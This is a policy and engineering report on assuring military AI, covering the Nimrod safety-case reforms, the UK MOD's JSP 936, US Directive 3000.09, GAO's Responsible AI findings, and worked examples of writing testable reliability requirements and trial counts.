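The fatal hazard was already on the list, so identifying it took no unusual foresight. Officials could have stopped the sign-off with a simple rule that no safety case is complete while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains open. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, might also have objected, but they took no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed.

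### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" because the official definition required "a compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". An author who starts from that conclusion has little reason to look for evidence against it. Haddon-Cave proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

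He also recommended that:

- the regulator or the armed services write and maintain each case, instead of outsourcing it to industry
- front-line operators and maintenance crews have a major role in the work
- each type of aircraft have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks

Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough to save XV230, since the MOD's own team rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave also called for an independent airworthiness authority, which addresses that problem more directly. The MOD accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new authority, according to the December 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, still calls the documents safety cases. However, its chapter on common mistakes uses the Nimrod as an example.

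Some of those mistakes were known before the Nimrod crash. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what staff were doing. Haddon-Cave repeated these criticisms and also warned about the diagrams engineers use to set out an argument. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

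### What "dependable" means in JSP 936

The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936, applies to nearly all the department's AI, from targeting software to personnel tools. It relates dependability to how much a user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation" of a system in a given context. That context includes the task, the surroundings, the limits on the system and people's role in operating it.

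This definition of "dependable" is close to what this report calls trustworthiness, and it ties the term to an operating envelope. But the directive sets no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the officials who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Each project must set its own performance targets and demonstrate them with confidence that suits the risk. A project could set a target of 90% or 99% for the drone's software and comply either way, provided the risk owner accepted the reasoning.

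JSP 936 distinguishes between what teams "must" do and what they "should" do:

| Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them | State how each requirement will be demonstrated, with measures of acceptable performance |
| Test across the operating envelope, including its edges | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
| Keep training, test and verification data separate | Collect the verification data separately from the training data, where possible |
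| Send an annual statement on AI ethics to one of the MOD's most senior officials | Have independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects |

The drone's engineers would therefore have to test their software across its operating envelope, but the directive only recommends that they justify the amount and kind of testing. They would have to explain the missing camouflage nets in that justification.

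Teams must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the envelope. After an update, they must repeat old tests as well as run new ones. They must include the AI's safety risks in the safety case for the wider system. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The MOD accepts that for some uses the difficulty of assuring AI "will simply present too much risk", and teams must not use AI in those cases.

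A team that cannot comply with one of these requirements may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. The directive's cover note describes the whole document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

#### Who approves the risk

A project's ethical risk rating determines how senior its approver must be. A service or other large defence organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to department-wide committees, and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary (a top civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

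Teams base the rating on the risk that remains when safeguards are in place "and working as intended". Suppose the drone project's risk would be major without safeguards, but the team expects analysts to catch most of the software's mistakes and so rates it moderate. The service can then approve the project without going to a department-wide committee, even if nobody has tested how many mistakes the analysts catch. The US Army made a similar assumption about Patriot crews. The MOD could let a safeguard lower the rating only after a test shows that the safeguard works.

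#### No worse than before

When AI replaces people or older technology, JSP 936 allows the project to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is one way to choose a threshold, and a sensible starting point, because demanding perfect software could leave the forces with a more dangerous human process.

But an average can hide a change in the kind of mistake. Suppose human analysts wrongly mark 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and the software wrongly marks only four. If all four are among the 20 tractors in the test, the software wrongly marks 20% of tractors. In farming country where half the civilian vehicles are tractors, it would wrongly mark 10% of civilian vehicles, ten times the analysts' average of 1%. A fair comparison would have to use the mix of vehicles where the drone will fly.

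### Use on real projects

There appears to be no public example of a named AI system that passed or failed an assessment under JSP 936. The MOD has not published an assurance case for one either, so outsiders cannot see what thresholds its projects chose.

The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the directive is working. Every part of the department has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and several have updated their own policies. The report credits JSP 936 with helping project teams to proceed "with greater confidence". It also says the work is "at a formative stage" and that turning policy into guidance for particular uses is "ongoing". The senior officers check that their organisations have suitable processes, but they do not test or certify systems. All of them reported a shortage of qualified staff.

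The MOD may have better evidence that it has not released. When it published the directive, it said that staff already had access to a collection of good-practice case studies. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for AI project teams. In December 2025, members of the MOD's ethics panel suggested using case studies to show how the department had applied its principles and asked for an explanation of the term "AI Assurance", according to the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

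The main public addition in 2026 is the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook includes templates for describing a model and the wider system, and a map of the evidence teams need at each stage. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Templates make it easier to compare projects, but they don't settle how much evidence is enough. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and listed the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas of difficulty. They considered the directive a useful foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills. JSP 936 also requires teams to monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but the Center for Strategic and International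 Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that this had not yet led to concrete contract terms.

### Who chooses the claims

The MOD argues for tailoring mainly because it uses AI for very different purposes. A single accuracy threshold for a personnel chatbot and a targeting system would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in a German research project considered assurance cases flexible and cost-efficient because engineers can concentrate on what contributes to safety.

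The author of a tailored case can choose claims that the system already meets. The drone's case allows the software to wrongly mark up to 1% of civilian vehicles, and in the laboratory it wrongly marked 0.4%. If the drone flies over 10,000 civilian vehicles and 20 armoured ones, the software would wrongly mark 40 civilian vehicles at that rate and correctly mark about 19 armoured ones. About two-thirds of the vehicles it marks would be civilian, even though it meets its threshold.

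Authors can also choose the evidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of British and EU assurance requirements for AI in public services, found that excluding disputed questions raised the reported accuracy. Suppose the drone's engineers started with 1,100 images of armoured vehicles and discarded 100 because experts disagreed about what they showed. If the software had marked 40 of the discarded images, its score on the full set would have been 89%, just below the threshold, instead of 94%.

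Independent review, the usual remedy, is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. To be useful, a reviewer needs to read the evidence, rerun some of the tests and have the authority to withhold approval. Even then, reviewers may disagree. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result, but the German project found it hard to define objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. Reviewers also need expertise in both safety and data science, and the MOD is already short of qualified staff.

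Written counter-arguments make disagreements easier to see. Someone outside the project would write the strongest reasons to doubt the safety case's top claim, and the case's author would have to answer each one with evidence, a narrower claim or a named official's acceptance of the risk. *Defeater Cards* cites attempts to generate such doubts with language models, which could save scarce experts some time. But the Nimrod team had a written list of hazards and signed off the case anyway, so unanswered doubts about serious harm need to block approval automatically.

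The MOD could also have the analysts who will use the drone's software set the top claim and its thresholds before the developer starts the case. The developer would still choose the argument and the evidence. If the analysts required at least half of the marked vehicles to be armoured, in the mix of traffic they expected, the software in this example would fail.

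## US policy on autonomous weapons: "appropriate" judgment and "reliable" AI

The MOD's directive at least defines "dependable", though it leaves each project to choose its thresholds. The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define that phrase. The phrase was already in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and officials kept it in the 2023 revision. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. As far as the public record shows, officials have turned these words into reviews, task lists and appointments, but not into thresholds.

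### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Suppose the Army buys a drone that can circle over an area for 30 minutes and attack tanks. If the operator picks out one column of tanks and the drone pursues it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a type of vehicle as a specific group.

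The directive permits autonomous weapons, so "human judgment" cannot mean that a person approves every target. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. But the glossary does not define "human judgment", "appropriate" or "reliable", so it leaves open how much a commander must know or decide.

The glossary does define "failure", and more broadly than the Navy did for its minehunting vehicle. A failure can result from human error, jamming, software faults or "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Both Patriot shootdowns would count as unintended engagements, whether the fault lay with the software, the crew or the Tornado's transponder.

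Designers have to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The qualification is sensible, because a weapon could otherwise meet the requirement by never firing. However, "acceptable" is no easier to test than "minimize".

### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

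In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare and situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, while a drone operator may have half an hour to look for civilians. If the Pentagon required a person to approve every shot, the ship might not survive, but a rule loose enough for the ship would require almost no judgment from the drone operator.

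Human Rights Watch (2023) replied that the revised directive "misses an opportunity to add clarity" to the ambiguities of the 2012 version, although it recognised the value of human judgment. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the new text again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", but it mainly clarified which weapons need a senior review. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

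The official argument explains why a directive covering many kinds of weapon has no single standard, but it doesn't justify testing a particular weapon without one. For its drone, the Army could require the operator to watch live video and be able to cancel an attack until five seconds before impact, or it could require only that a commander check the area an hour before launch. Both requirements fit the directive, but if a bus of civilians enters the area after the commander's check, only the first gives anyone a chance to cancel the attack. Testers can test either requirement once someone has written it down.

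### Holding a review and reaching a result

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for Research and Engineering. Without approval, the instruction in the directive's flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system." This requirement is stronger than the law on operational testing, which lets the Pentagon start full production after an unfavourable report.

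The reviewers have to verify a list of points, including these:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise it | The system, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or stops them or asks the operator | No separate question |
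| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions | Tests "assess" reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate question | Tests have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency with them | The use of AI will be consistent with them |
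| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Several of these points require officials to do something without requiring a particular result. Suppose testers run 50 trials of the drone and it attacks a tractor in one of them. They have assessed its reliability, whether or not the result is acceptable. When the Department of Defense announced the revised directive, it summarized the requirement more strongly, as a weapon that "has demonstrated appropriate performance" and reliability. That wording would require a result, but it still doesn't specify a number.

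The directive's general policy requires the tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated and is robust enough to minimise failures. But the three reviewers would still have to decide whether attacking one tractor in 50 trials was acceptable. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of wrong attacks as high as 9%. If the Army launched 1,000 drones in similar conditions, about 20 would attack the wrong thing at the rate seen in the trials, and about 90 at the higher rate. Either approving or rejecting the drone would be consistent with the directive.

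The requirement to demonstrate fast reprogramming would be easier to turn into a pass mark. Testers could plant a fault in the drone's software and require engineers to fix it within 48 hours. Demonstrating that operators can exercise appropriate judgment is harder, because testers first have to know which decisions the operators are supposed to make.

#### Exemptions, updates and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt if the Army proposed it today to defend a base against missiles. According to Hawley, the software was in this mode when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White.

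The exemption is reasonable, given how little time crews have against missiles. The directive still requires realistic tests of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, however the services buy them. But senior officials outside an exempt weapon's own service do not decide whether the results are good enough.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's recognition software every month. No single update may seem substantial, but after a year the software could behave quite differently from the approved version. Engineers have to check that each change has not weakened critical safety features, and the operational test office can demand further tests. To catch gradual changes, the engineers would also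 need to compare each new version with the approved one, not only with last month's.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. But the directive sets no deadline for the missed review, so a drone that the Army rushed into service for one emergency could stay in use for years without it. The F-35 programme had the same problem with delivery conditions that had no deadlines.

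### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

The Secretary of Defense adopted the ethical principles in February 2020. The directive now repeats them and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Each principle comes with a sentence of explanation:

| Principle | Operative words | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Very little, until someone defines "appropriate" |
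| Equitable | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Whether the team took any steps |
| Traceable | "appropriate understanding" of the technology among relevant staff | Whether documents exist and staff can explain the system |
| Reliable | "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing and assurance within them | Whether the uses are written down and the tests took place |
| Governable | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehave | Whether the system stops when told to |

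"Governable" comes closest to a pass-or-fail test, but the Army would still have to state how quickly the drone must stop and whether it must stop while an enemy is jamming its radio.

The explanation of "reliable" supplies two of the five things missing from "the truck shall be reliable", because a well-defined use gives the task and at least part of the operating envelope. The explanation does not give a definition of failure, a threshold or a level of confidence. The drone could mistake half of all tractors for tanks and still satisfy the wording, as long as the Army had tested it for its stated use.

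The directive tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. The Under Secretary must also oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. The directive sets no deadline for either task.

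Meanwhile, officials built an organisation around the principles, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) describes. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary signed a memo with six "tenets" for what the department calls Responsible AI. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway expanded them into 64 lines of effort and assigned these to offices across the department. One of the first to be completed was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component, meaning a service, agency or command. In 2023 the CDAO published a toolkit that takes project teams through questions about a system's risks.

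By April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, which put completion at 55%, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This figure measures administrative progress, and a completed line provides no direct evidence about any AI system. A Responsible AI lead could help the drone's team write a good threshold, but the department can count the appointment as complete before the lead has read any requirements.

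The plan also had two aims that can conflict. GAO describes Responsible AI as a way both to make AI systems more trustworthy and to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy. Good test results can serve both aims, but bad results give an office that wants users to trust AI a reason to play them down, even though a concern for trustworthiness would require publicising them.

### What GAO found in ten projects

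Congress asked GAO to review how the department was carrying out its guidance. Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes gives the main answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 4 of 10 said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets |
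| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it and 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some and 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies | 9 components had set one up in guidance or begun to |

The answers about requirements are the most worrying, because testers check a system against its requirements. If no requirement reflects the tenets, a project can pass every test without anyone checking whether it follows the guidance. The four officials who had identified no risks may have been working on harmless projects, or nobody may have looked for risks.

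The answers about monitoring would matter most for an autonomous weapon, because senior reviewers must verify that a "monitoring regime is in place" before it is fielded, and "don't know" would not be good enough. Some of GAO's ten projects were not weapons, though, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some were at an early stage.

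Czyz also explained why teams could depart from the tenets. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she told NPR, and not a department instruction. However, Directive 3000.09 requires teams that build AI for weapons to keep it consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. The directive places no such requirement on a team building a planning tool for a headquarters, even if commanders use the tool to choose targets.

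GAO found four projects without matching requirements among the ten it reviewed, but warned that the ten do not represent the whole department. CDAO officials had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects with this gap would run from 12% to 74%, which is too wide to establish how common the gap is.

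Two of the survey responses describe practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent could not get Responsible AI tools on classified systems, which many weapons projects use. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Air Force could test such a model's behaviour but would struggle to show that staff had the "appropriate understanding" that the traceability principle requires.

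#### Three people and a council without a charter

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to help with such problems. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That left one person for every 126 known use cases. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The Pentagon moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, so the two offices meant to write testable requirements together now answer to the same official.

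The department also had a Responsible AI Working Council, where components could compare their methods, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components told GAO they had problems during this gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while it was building its own oversight structure.

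GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and write a charter defining the council's responsibilities and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October, NPR reported. The recommendations are sensible, since three people cannot advise hundreds of projects. But a full staff and a regular council could hold many more reviews without agreeing on what error rate makes an AI system unreliable. The directive had already assigned that job in 2023, but the department would have to give it to them.

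Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks such processes are not worth the delay. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That month he also issued an AI strategy that redefined Responsible AI, which matters for the language model case discussed later. His argument may justify accepting a less reliable weapon, but it is no reason to leave the required reliability unstated. Lowering the required success rate from 99% to 90% would cut the zero-failure test from 299 trials to 29, at 95% confidence. An official who wants the drone sooner could choose the lower rate and record the reason.

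### Changes under way in December 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The memo directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that it also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on 3 September, and there appears to be no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

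The Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the directive's main rules into law a few days after Trump signed the memo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and a fail-safe would have to allow manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

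Testers could check most of these features on the drone by trying to stop it and then reading its records. Some of the wording, such as "adequate" monitoring data, is still vague, and even if the stop button works, an operator might not notice the bus in time to press it. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This repository could be more useful than a better definition, because near misses are much more common than wrong shootdowns and would give testers realistic cases to repeat.

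The operational test office would have an added legal duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies, with far fewer people to carry it out. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that the Senate's provisions would effectively override the update Trump had ordered. Officials can rewrite a directive themselves, but only Congress can change a law. The provisions were not law in early December, as the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026, text dated 8 December) still had to pass.

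The Pentagon is also planning a new headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' separate drone projects under one four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. By the end of December, its planners are due to discuss with Congress what powers it should have to buy equipment. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

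Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would cover the new one. The command's drones would need a senior review unless they were exempt. However, the directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons, and gives other combatant commanders duties only for using them. If the new command starts buying its own drones, the Pentagon will have to extend those testing duties to it. Otherwise the drones would still have to be tested, but the directive would not make the command responsible for testing them.

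## The Pentagon's AI test guidance: rewriting a vague requirement

Directive 3000.09 told Pentagon officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for AI but did not supply any. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the department issued a manual and two guidebooks on testing AI. Only the manual is binding, and it requires programmes to measure an AI system's errors but sets no limit on them.

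Suppose the Army wants a robotic scout car to drive ahead of supply convoys and warn them of ambushes. The car carries a camera and software trained on pictures of vehicles. When the software identifies an enemy vehicle, the car signals the convoy to turn back. The draft requirement reads, "The car shall reliably identify hostile vehicles."

### One binding manual and two guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The services have to follow it. The Director of the operational test office has to approve any departure from the manual for systems on the office's oversight list.

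The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples labelled with the right answer. The manual would apply to the scout car. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes the language models discussed later. The Pentagon plans to add both once it has mature procedures for testing them.

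Two Department of Defense guidebooks advise government engineers on developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in February, covers AI components and the systems that contain them. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. The September guidebook's scope note says it is "not a directive", so a programme manager can disregard its advice unless another rule requires the same thing. Other department regulations require scientific test design, for example.

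All three documents appear to remain current. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included 5000.101 and showed no amendments, so the exclusion of generative AI still applied. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the February guidebook and shows no withdrawal. The log omits the September guidebook, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has withdrawn it.

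The office that produced the guidebooks can also issue binding rules. In February 2026 it published the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual for testing how well systems resist cyberattack. The July list had no equivalent manual for developmental testing of AI.

### What the manual requires

The manual requires the scout car's test plan to include measures of the software's performance, "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". The plan must also describe the data behind the software and the software's known limitations. Finally, it must include a plan for monitoring the car in service, so that the Army notices when changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing.

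The manual's strongest safeguard is a set of test data that operational testers must withhold from the developer. This set must share no examples with the training data, and it should include new kinds of examples, such as muddy tanks if the training pictures showed only clean ones. A developer who has seen the test pictures can adjust the software until it gets them right, and the score is then a poor measure of how the software will handle other vehicles.

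The manual defines the three measures but leaves the programme to set a pass mark for each. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of other vehicles as hostile. Its scores depend on the mix of vehicles:

| Measure | What it means | Test set of 500 hostile and 500 other vehicles | Road with 20 hostile and 980 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hostile vehicles that the software finds | 95% | 95% |
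| Precision | Share of its "hostile" reports that are correct | 98% | 49% |
| Accuracy | Share of all its answers that are correct | 96.5% | 98% |

On the road, about half the warnings would be false, for the same reason as in the British reconnaissance drone example. A programme could include all three measures in its plan and still report only the scores from the test set.

The manual suggests retraining a model until it reaches "the required performance metrics", which officials are supposed to have defined when they wrote the requirements. The scout car's tester would look up the requirement and find only the word "reliably". The manual's glossary defines "reliable" by adding "consistent and accurate outputs" and quick recovery from interruptions to the Pentagon's 2020 principle, but it gives no figures for consistency, accuracy or recovery time.

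Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This measures trust, so a high score would not make up for tanks the system missed.

### Too detailed or too general

The September guidebook describes the requirements testers receive for autonomous behaviour as often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and also as too broad, too narrow or inconsistent. It adds that good testing is nearly impossible when the requirements are bad.

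The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. Engineers who do not specialise in autonomy may try to specify the behaviour in full. They write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool", but the tool is an object, so no arm can obey both rules. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list will leave out something that later enters the workspace. Once they have covered every case they can think of, the autonomy designer has no decisions left to make.

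Alternatively, reviewers may strike out each description of the behaviour as untestable or too vague, until only a very general statement is left. The designer then has to guess what the buyer wants, and the tester has nothing to check the result against.

The scout car's requirement could go wrong in the same two ways. "Reliably identify hostile vehicles" is too general. Requiring the software to look for a turret of a certain shape above tracks of a certain length would be too detailed. The developer couldn't use whatever features work best, and the software would miss a tank whose tracks were hidden by tall grass.

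The guidebook advises authors to state what the system should do, not how, unless the method matters. They should also specify which decisions the machine will make, ask for the minimum capability needed, use measurable goals and check the requirements for conflicts. It says testers should help with the drafting. The February guidebook goes further, asking testers to make sure that each requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test programme is possible.

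### Rewriting "shall reliably identify hostile vehicles"

The word "hostile" is a problem even before "reliably" is, because a camera image cannot show which side a vehicle is on, and two armies may use the same model of tank. The Army could give the software a list of the models each side uses and a radio feed of friendly vehicles' positions. But jamming can interrupt the feed, leaving the software in a similar position to the Patriot crew that got no answer from the Tornado's transponder. The software should treat missing information as a reason for doubt, not as evidence that a vehicle is hostile.

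The Army therefore has to define the correct answer for each kind of vehicle, including when the software must abstain by answering "unsure":

| Vehicle | Friendly positions | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only the enemy uses | Current or out of date | Hostile |
| Model that both sides use | Current | Not hostile if a friendly vehicle is there, otherwise hostile |
| Model that both sides use | Out of date because of jamming | Unsure |
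| Armoured vehicle on neither side's list | Current or out of date | Unsure |
| Civilian vehicle, or model that only friendly forces use | Current or out of date | Not hostile |

The fourth row deals with the problem of incomplete lists from the robot-arm example. If the enemy brings a new vehicle model, the car stops and a soldier looks at that vehicle.

A missed detection is a hostile vehicle that the software does not report as hostile within five seconds. A false alarm is a "hostile" report about a vehicle that is not hostile. An unnecessary "unsure" also counts as an error, since otherwise the software could avoid errors by always answering "unsure". If the correct answer is "unsure", a guess counts as an error even when it is right.

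One encounter with one vehicle counts as one trial, because pictures of the same tank taken a fraction of a second apart provide almost no independent evidence. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 150 during a five-second encounter, so a developer who scored each picture separately could turn 59 encounters into 8,850 trials.

The consequences of each error help set the thresholds. A missed detection could lead the convoy into an ambush, while a false alarm delays it and may leave it waiting on an exposed road. False alarms still need the lower percentage limit, because most vehicles on the road are harmless. On the road with 20 hostile and 980 other vehicles, a 5% limit on missed detections allows one, and a 2% limit on false alarms allows about 20. The September guidebook also suggests using human performance as a benchmark. The Army could show trained soldiers the same vehicles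 and count their mistakes.

The requirement might now read:

*In daylight, at distances of 200 to 1,000 metres, the software shall give the correct answer within five seconds for at least 95% of hostile vehicles, 98% of non-hostile vehicles and 95% of vehicles for which the correct answer is "unsure". It shall do so in desert, farmland, forest and towns, in clear weather, rain and fog, with and without jamming. Testers shall demonstrate each figure at 95% confidence in every combination of these conditions. The Army shall not use the car to lead convoys in any combination in which the software fails.*

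This version is long, and officers could reasonably dispute every number in it, but they could settle those disputes before the test.

### Why the test needs 1,416 trials

Four terrains, three kinds of weather and two jamming states make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Demonstrating 95% success at 95% confidence takes 59 trials without an error, by the zero-failure formula used for the driverless truck. Doing this for hostile vehicles in every combination takes 59 × 24 = 1,416 trials, or about 142 days at ten a day.

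Demonstrating 98% success on non-hostile vehicles takes another 149 error-free trials, and the "unsure" cases take another 59. The total is 267 trials per combination, or 6,408 across all combinations.

Even software that made only one mistake per 1,000 trials would probably fail this test, because its chance of completing the 1,416 trials with hostile vehicles without an error would be only 24%. Allowing one error per combination would make the test fairer to the developer, but testers would need 93 trials for each combination, or 2,232 in total.

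The 24 combinations also leave out most of what could affect the software. The September guidebook lists illumination, snow, sun angle, vegetation, bystanders and many other factors, and estimates that an autonomous system could face "billions to trillions of combinations". Adding three factors with two states each, such as winter or summer, morning or afternoon, and clean or muddy vehicles, would raise the combinations to 192 and the trials with hostile vehicles to 11,328. The requirement is testable in principle, but the Army could not run a test that large.

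### Designed experiments

Designed experiments reduce the number of trials by using results from one combination to learn about others. If testers treat all 24 combinations separately, they have to estimate 24 success rates. If the effects of terrain, weather and jamming simply add up, they need to estimate only seven numbers: a starting value, three differences between terrains, two between kinds of weather and one for jamming. Each trial in foggy farmland then also provides information about fog in the forest.

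In a balanced test, the precision of the estimates depends roughly on the number of trials per unknown. Keeping that number at 59 gives a rough idea of the saving for hostile vehicles:

| What testers assume | Unknowns | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination may behave differently | 24 | 1,416 |
| Any two factors may affect each other, but there is no further effect from all three | 18 | 1,062 |
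| The effects of the three factors simply add up | 7 | 413 |

The reduction in trials grows with the number of factors. With the three extra factors, testing each combination separately takes 11,328 trials, but a model that adds the factors' effects together has only ten unknowns and needs about 590.

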